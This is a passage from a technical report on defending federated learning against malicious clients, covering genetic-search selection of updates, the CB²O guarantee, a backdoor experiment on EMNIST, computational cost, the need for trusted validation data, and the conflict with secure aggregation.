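Here $\theta_i$ is agent $i$'s model, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the average favours a low $G$. With $\alpha = 10$, a model whose $G$ is 0.4 higher than another's gets about 1/55 of the other's weight. The agent moves its model towards $m$ and adds random noise, which helps the swarm explore.

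García Trillos and colleagues prove that the honest agents' models approach the target even if malicious agents send almost anything. Let $V(t)$ be the average squared distance between the honest models and the target at time $t$. Until the models are as close as the designer wants,

$$V(t) \le V(0)\, e^{-(1-\vartheta)(2\lambda - d\sigma^2)\,t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards $m$, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\vartheta$ is a margin between 0 and 1.

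Unlike the guarantees for the median or Krum, this one doesn't require an honest majority. Any positive share of honest agents is enough if $\beta$ is small enough and $\alpha$ is large enough, because honest agents can recognise good models by measuring $L$ and $G$. But the proof makes several strong assumptions:

- The number of agents is effectively infinite.
- All honest agents have the same loss function, which amounts to IID data.
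- Exactly one model is best on both measures, and no model far from it scores well on both.
- Some honest agents start arbitrarily close to the target.
- The noise is weak enough that $d\sigma^2 < 2\lambda$.

The requirement about starting points is especially hard to meet for a large neural network. The fraction $\beta$ must be smaller than the share of agents that are honest and start near the target. If that share were one in a million, a swarm would need more than a million agents for the selected group to contain even one model.

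The designer also needs a $G$ that detects the attack. García Trillos and colleagues say different attacks may need different choices of $G$. The theorem gives no method for finding a suitable $G$ when a backdoor's trigger is unknown.

### What the swarm experiment tested

The experiments used a practical version called FedCB²O on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits with 47 classes. The 100 agents were in two groups, one of which had upside-down images. Each group had 35 honest agents with 500 images each and 15 malicious agents with 1,200 images each. The malicious agents labelled capital Os as zeros.

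To calculate $G$, an honest agent compared each downloaded model with its own, class by class, and took the largest increase in loss:

$$G_j(\theta) = \max_c \left[ L_{j,c}(\theta) - L_{j,c}(\theta^j) \right]$$

Here $\theta^j$ is agent $j$'s own model and $L_{j,c}$ is the loss on its images from class $c$. A model that is good overall but bad at capital Os should get a high $G$. These are the average results over three runs:

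| Setting | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on capital O | Capital O read as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, agents use loss only | 84.3% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| Attack, agents use loss and $G$ | 82.8% | 55.7% | 38.7% |
| Attackers removed | 82.8% | 63.5% | 31.1% |
| Attackers behave honestly | 84.4% | 63.8% | 32.2% |

With loss alone, overall accuracy was 1.5 points higher under attack than with the attackers removed. If the 47 classes are equally common, losing 23 points on one of them lowers overall accuracy by only half a point, and the attackers' extra images for the other classes raised it by more than that. A genetic algorithm that uses overall accuracy as its fitness score could choose the attackers' updates because they improve that score.

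García Trillos and colleagues describe FedCB²O's results as comparable to those without attackers. That is true of overall accuracy, but on capital Os the method recovered only about two thirds of the lost accuracy. The comparison without attackers was also easier, because it used only one group of agents and no upside-down images.

The way $G$ was measured may explain part of the gap. Each honest agent used 100 validation images, about two per class, so an honest model could get a high $G$ by misclassifying one unusual letter. A genetic algorithm whose fitness score included the worst class would also need more data. With 500 images in ten equal classes, the standard error for a class with 80% accuracy is 5.7 points, compared with 1.8 points for the whole set.

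The proof doesn't cover the version tested. In the theorem, $G$ is a fixed function, but in the experiment $G$ depended on each agent's own changing model. Agents also downloaded only 20 models per round, favouring agents whose earlier models had done well on their data. The experiment tested one attack and included no robust aggregators such as the median.

### What a genetic search can guarantee

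Genetic selection of client updates seems to have no published guarantee comparable to the bounds for the trimmed mean or the theorem for CB²O. The work on GAFL, FLOwGA, EvoCSFL and FedGP relies on experiments, and Rudolph's convergence proof is about finding the highest score, not whether the score is right.

A weak guarantee does follow from standard statistics, at least for masks. With $M$ possible masks and $n$ random validation images, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray by chance, shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every mask's measured accuracy is within

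$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. The images have to be representative, and the updates can't depend on them, so the server needs fresh images in each round.

Ten clients give 1,023 masks. With 500 validation images and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 10 points. Suppose the server uses accuracy as the fitness, starts the search with every mask that keeps a single client, and never discards the best mask found. The final model's true accuracy is then at most about 21 points below that of the best honest client's own model, even if the other nine clients are malicious. Reducing this bound to two points would take about 53,000 images. The guarantee covers only average accuracy on data like the validation set, so a model that has a backdoor or fails on images of children can still satisfy it.

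## What does it cost in computation, trusted data and privacy?

FedAvg computes one average per round, while a genetic search builds and tests hundreds of models. A server can usually handle this if there are few clients and few rounds. The search also has two requirements that faster hardware can't meet. The server needs clean labelled data to score the models, and a search over updates only works if the server can see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

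### The server's work per round

Suppose the search has a population of $P$ masks and runs for $G$ generations. For each mask, the server builds a model and validates it, so the work per round is

$$W = P \times G \times (C_{\text{build}} + C_{\text{val}})$$

Building a model means averaging up to $n$ updates with $d$ parameters each, which takes about $nd$ operations. Validating it means running it on $V$ images, at a cost of $F$ operations per image. This gives

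$$W \approx PG\,(nd + VF)$$

Selection, crossover and mutation handle only $n$ bits per mask, so their cost is negligible.

In a fully connected network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication per image, so $F$ is about $d$. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at many positions, so $F$ is much larger than $d$. A filter applied at every position in a 28 × 28 image uses each weight 784 times.

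The statistical rules require no validation. Finding the median by sorting takes time proportional to $nd \log n$. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) notes that a selection algorithm, which finds the middle value without a full sort, takes about $nd$ on average, the same order as the mean. It also gives $n^2d$ for Krum, which compares every pair of clients. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) gives $nd \log n$ for the trimmed mean. FedGreed's greedy ranking needs at most $2n-1$ validations, one per client to sort them and up to $n-1$ more to test the averages.

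Take 50 clients, a fully connected network with a million parameters, 500 validation images, and a search with 50 masks and ten generations:

| Method | Work | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $nd$ | 0.05 billion |
| Median, by selection | $nd$ | 0.05 billion |
| Trimmed mean, or median by sorting | $nd \log n$ | 0.28 billion |
| Krum | $n^2d$ | 2.5 billion |
| Greedy ranking | $(2n-1)VF$ | 50 billion |
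| Genetic algorithm | $PG(nd+VF)$ | 275 billion |

These counts leave out constant factors, so only the large differences are meaningful. The genetic algorithm does about 5,500 times as much computation as averaging and 110 times as much as Krum, but less than six times as much as greedy ranking. Most of this computation is validation, which any method that tests models must do.

The methods' order by computation can change as the federation grows. Krum's computation increases with the square of the number of clients, so with this network it would overtake the genetic algorithm's at about 810 clients. Greedy ranking could need more than 500 validations with more than 250 clients. Both comparisons assume that the genetic algorithm still tests only 500 masks, which may be too few to find a good one among so many clients.

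Operation counts are also only a rough guide to running time. For example, a server can calculate all the distances Krum needs with a few large matrix multiplications, which modern processors do very quickly, so Krum may run faster than its count suggests.

A search over updates also takes more memory than averaging. With FedAvg, the server can add each update to a running total and then delete it. With a genetic search, the server has to keep all the updates until the search finishes, as it does with Krum and the median. At four bytes per parameter, the 50 updates in the example take up 200 megabytes.

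### How long FedGP takes

Pacioni and colleagues timed FedGP, which evolves a new aggregation formula in each round, in both their 2025 comparison and their 2026 resilience study:

| Experiment | Clients | FedAvg | FedGP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, 2025 | 5 | 441 s | 3,336 s | 7.6 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 2025 | 5 | 24 s | 445 s | 18.8 |
| PathMNIST, 2026 | 10 | 305 s | 4,225 s | 13.9 |
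| Fashion-MNIST, 2026 | 10 | 174 s | 5,029 s | 29.0 |

The times must include client training, because averaging a few small models takes a fraction of a second. The ratios therefore depend on how long training takes. The extra time is more informative, and ranged from 7 minutes on PneumoniaMNIST to 81 minutes on Fashion-MNIST. The 2025 times are less reliable because other users sometimes ran programs on the same servers.

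In the 2026 study, each run had five rounds, with up to about 500 candidate formulas per round. On PathMNIST, the extra time was about 13 minutes per round, or 1.6 seconds per candidate, which is slow for a small network. Validating one candidate in the earlier example takes about half a billion operations, which a processor performing ten trillion operations per second would finish in far less than a millisecond. FedGP's convolutional network probably needs more computation, but the gap is so large that overheads such as loading data may account for much of the time. Pacioni and colleagues ran the genetic programming on the CPU and tested the models on GPUs, so moving models between the two may also have added time. Better software might make FedGP considerably faster.

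Testing all 1,023 non-empty subsets of ten clients, at 1.6 seconds each, would take about 27 minutes per round. It would always find the subset with the best score, although FedGP can also build formulas that no subset can match. With eight clients or fewer, there are at most 255 subsets, so a genetic search that tests 500 masks is pointless.

Exhaustive search over subsets of clients soon becomes impossible as the federation grows. With 20 clients, it would take about 19 days per round at FedGP's speed. With 100 clients, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ subsets, and testing a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

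In their 2025 study, Pacioni and colleagues described the overhead as a significant limitation to wider adoption, although in the abstract they also called it "tractable" when a central server coordinates the training. In their 2026 study, they argued that it isn't an operational obstacle, because the server does the extra work, clients don't have to pause, and aggregation might happen only weekly or monthly.

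That is reasonable for a few hospitals that update a shared model once a month. But training in these experiments was synchronous, so clients couldn't start the next round until the server had finished its search. At 13 minutes per round, the search would add four and a half days to a model that needs 500 rounds, and three months to one that needs 10,000. Aggregating once a week would make the delay negligible, but 500 rounds would then take almost ten years.

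### EvoCSFL's four seconds

EvoCSFL, which selects clients before they train, has a much smaller measured overhead. With 100 clients on CINIC-10, Lin and colleagues found that it added 3.98 seconds to a round that took 9.2 minutes on average. The overhead is therefore

$$\frac{3.98}{9.2 \times 60} \approx 0.007$$

or about 0.7%. Lin and colleagues print it as 70%, which must be a misprint, since 70% of 9.2 minutes is more than six minutes. The memory overhead is also small. Even with 10,000 clients, EvoCSFL used 0.667 megabytes, compared with 56.25 for the model itself.

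The search is fast because a surrogate predicts the score of each group of clients without building or testing a model. Each prediction takes 0.716 milliseconds. The search makes about 45,000 predictions, which would take 32 seconds one at a time, so the server presumably makes them in batches. Scoring that many groups by training with each for a full round would take about 287 days.

But that comparison exaggerates what the surrogate saves, because the surrogate saves computation only if the alternative is real training. Here the score is a simple formula that the server can calculate directly from the clients' records, while the surrogate needs more than 100,000 multiplications to approximate it.

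The surrogate's training data also requires work from clients. In each round, EvoCSFL scores 300 new groups and adds 200 from earlier rounds. Scoring them takes the server little computation, but it relies on records from clients that have already trained, calculated the loss on their own examples, and reported it along with their time and energy use.

A surrogate would save less in a defence that scores models on validation data, because it learns how accuracy depends on the mask from examples, and each example requires a full validation. If the server validates 150 masks to train the surrogate and another ten to check its best suggestions, it does 160 validations instead of 500, a saving of 68% before counting the time to train the surrogate. The clients also send new updates in every round, so the server may have to collect new examples each time.

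### Work for the clients

A server can avoid some of the computation by passing it on to the clients, but they may be phones with slow connections. The methods differ in who does the work:

| Approach | Server | Clients | Communication | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over received updates, as in FedGP | Hundreds of validations | Nothing extra | Same as FedAvg | The whole search |
| Search before training, as in EvoCSFL | Thousands of predictions | Measure loss, time and energy | A few extra numbers per client | The search, offset by choosing faster clients |
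| Clients score the candidates | Builds the candidates | Hundreds of validations each | Every candidate model | Until the slowest client finishes |
| Search over existing rules, as in the method by Pang and colleagues | Ordinary aggregation | Eight trial trainings | Eight times the usual amount, plus the real training | Eight trainings |

If clients are honest, EvoCSFL's search saves more time and energy than it uses. On CINIC-10 with uneven data, EvoCSFL trained 2.51 times as fast as FedAvg and used 34% as much energy. FedGP doesn't make this saving because it searches after the clients have trained.

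Having clients score the candidates removes the need for a validation set on the server, but it can greatly increase communication. In the example with a million parameters, a client normally downloads a four-megabyte model and uploads an update of the same size in each round. Downloading 500 candidates would add two gigabytes. The server could instead send each client all 50 updates, or 200 megabytes, and describe each candidate with a 50-bit mask. This cuts the extra traffic by 90%, but lets every client see every other client's update.

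### Making the search cheaper

Pacioni and colleagues propose several ways to speed up FedGP, including parallel evaluation, starting from earlier results and dropping weak candidates early. They haven't measured the effect of any of these, so the savings below are estimates.

The server can cache each mask's score to avoid testing the same mask twice. With ten clients, 500 random masks would include only about 396 different ones, and a genetic search should repeat itself more often because the masks in its population become more alike. FedGP has a crossover rate of 60% and a mutation rate of 40%. If the two operate independently, 24% of the children undergo neither and are copies of a parent. The server can use cached scores only until the next round, when the updates change.

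Testing candidates in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation. The 50 candidates in a generation don't depend on one another, so 50 processors could test them all at once. In the ideal case, this would cut FedGP's time per round from 13 minutes to about 16 seconds. Using more than 50 processors wouldn't help, because each generation can't start until the previous one finishes.

A warm start begins the search from good candidates instead of random ones. EvoCSFL starts from groups built with older selection methods, and Lin and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when they used only random selection to build them. They don't report how much time the better starting groups save. In a defence that searches over received updates, the server could start from the best masks of the previous round. This suits a fixed set of clients, such as ten hospitals that take part in every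 round, but not a changing group of phones.

Early stopping can apply to the whole search or to single candidates. EvoCSFL's search settled after about 150 iterations, so running it for 300 would have doubled the number of predictions for little gain. To stop early on single candidates, a server could test all 500 on 100 images, then test only the best 100 candidates on the remaining 400 images. This takes 90,000 image evaluations instead of 250,000, or 64% fewer. With 100 images, however, the measured accuracy of a model that is 80% accurate has a standard error of four points. The first stage would reliably remove models badly damaged by an attack, but it could also drop the best mask by chance.

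### Collecting and maintaining trusted data

Experiments understate how hard it is to get trusted data, because researchers can take it from a standard dataset. Kritharakis and colleagues, for example, gave the FedGreed server 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to use in choosing clients, as many as the average client had for training.

They say that trusted data is available in many applications. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, call this assumption often impractical in cross-device learning, where the server has no labelled data and collecting it would undermine the privacy that motivates federated learning. The two views may apply to different settings. A group of hospitals could perhaps contribute some scans with the patients' consent, but a company training a keyboard model would have to collect the kind of private messages that federated learning is supposed to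 leave on people's phones.

Labelling also takes time. If a radiologist needs three minutes per scan, 500 scans take 25 hours. Some statistical guarantees require fresh scans in every round, and labelling 500 new scans for each of 100 rounds would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

The server's trusted data must be good enough to judge the clients' models, but if the server had plenty of representative data, it could train a good model without any clients. Kritharakis and colleagues assume that the clients' combined data can represent the target population much better than the server's data does, which gives the server a reason to use federated learning. So the server probably has to judge the clients' models with worse data than they were trained on.

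The validation set also needs updating. If a keyboard model's validation messages are a year old, they won't contain this year's new words. An update that learns those words then gains nothing in the search, while any small loss of accuracy on old words counts against it, so the server may reject the updates that keep the model current. The operator also has to control who can edit the set, because anyone who can change its examples or labels can influence which updates are selected.

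SpectralKrum needs no trusted labelled data because it compares new updates with the pattern of past combined updates. But on very uneven CIFAR-10 data, Tripathi and colleagues found that it had no consistent advantage over simpler statistical rules under label-flipping or Min-Max attacks.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Xhemrishi and colleagues note that a server can use model-inversion attacks to infer a client's data from its update. AdaAggRL's server does this deliberately to score the clients.

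Secure aggregation hides each client's update with random numbers that cancel when the server adds the updates together. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which clients first convert their updates to whole numbers. Each pair of clients then agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock.

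Suppose three clients have updates of 10, 12 and 8, and the arithmetic wraps around at 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the secret number 37, clients 1 and 3 share 81, and clients 2 and 3 share 54:

| Client | Update | Secret numbers | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +37, +81 | 28 |
| 2 | 12 | −37, +54 | 29 |
| 3 | 8 | −81, −54 | 73 |

The values sent add up to 130, which wraps around to 30, the true sum of the updates. The server learns nothing useful from the individual values.

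A genetic search can't work with these values. To test the mask 110, which keeps clients 1 and 2, the server needs the sum of their updates, 22. But the values they sent add up to 57, because the numbers they share with client 3 no longer cancel. The server can test only the mask 111, which is plain averaging.

The clients could repeat the protocol for each mask, but hundreds of repetitions per round would be slow and would let the server work out individual updates. If the server knows that all three updates add up to 30 and that the first two add up to 22, it can calculate that client 3 sent 8. In general, $n$ sums are enough to calculate all $n$ updates, as long as no sum follows from the others. With ten clients, a search that tests hundreds of masks will almost certainly include ten such sums. FedGT limits this problem by testing only a few groups, which it chooses in advance so that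 the server can't isolate a single client.

Most other defences have the same conflict with privacy. *FORTA* (2025) calls it a fundamental challenge, because the server has to see the updates to detect malicious ones, but privacy requires hiding them from it. *CQSA* (2026) warns that secure aggregation limits the detection of Byzantine clients. Krum, the median and FedGreed all need more than the sum of updates that secure aggregation reveals.

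Krum is easier to adapt for privacy than a genetic search because it needs only the distances between updates. Some protocols let the server calculate these distances without seeing the updates, although Xhemrishi and colleagues caution that the distances might still leak information. A genetic search that scores models on validation data also needs the models themselves.

Encryption can support more rules, but it has drawbacks. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) splits each encrypted update among several servers, which can't read it unless they all collude. The servers decrypt only intermediate values that the protocol has multiplied by a secret random number. If that number is 3, the values 4 and 9 become 12 and 27, so the servers can still sort them without knowing the originals. This lets the servers apply Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust to private updates.

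The servers sort and compare masked values because doing so on values that stay encrypted takes much more computation. Kasyap and colleagues report that their system ran up to 100 times as fast as Prio and up to ten times as fast as ELSA, two earlier systems that also spread trust over several servers. Both of those systems also protect the updates, so the comparison doesn't show how much longer private aggregation takes than running Krum on unencrypted updates.

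A genetic search would be much harder to run this way. Sorting values only requires knowing their order, but measuring a model's accuracy requires running it on images. The servers would have to run hundreds of neural networks under encryption, or decrypt hundreds of candidate models, which would let anyone who sees them work out the individual updates by subtraction.

Selecting clients before training avoids most of this conflict. EvoCSFL's search uses records of loss, time and energy, so the ten clients it chooses could still send their updates through secure aggregation. The server would learn how badly the model performs on each client's data, which reveals less than a full update. But it couldn't inspect individual updates, so nothing would stop a malicious client it had selected.
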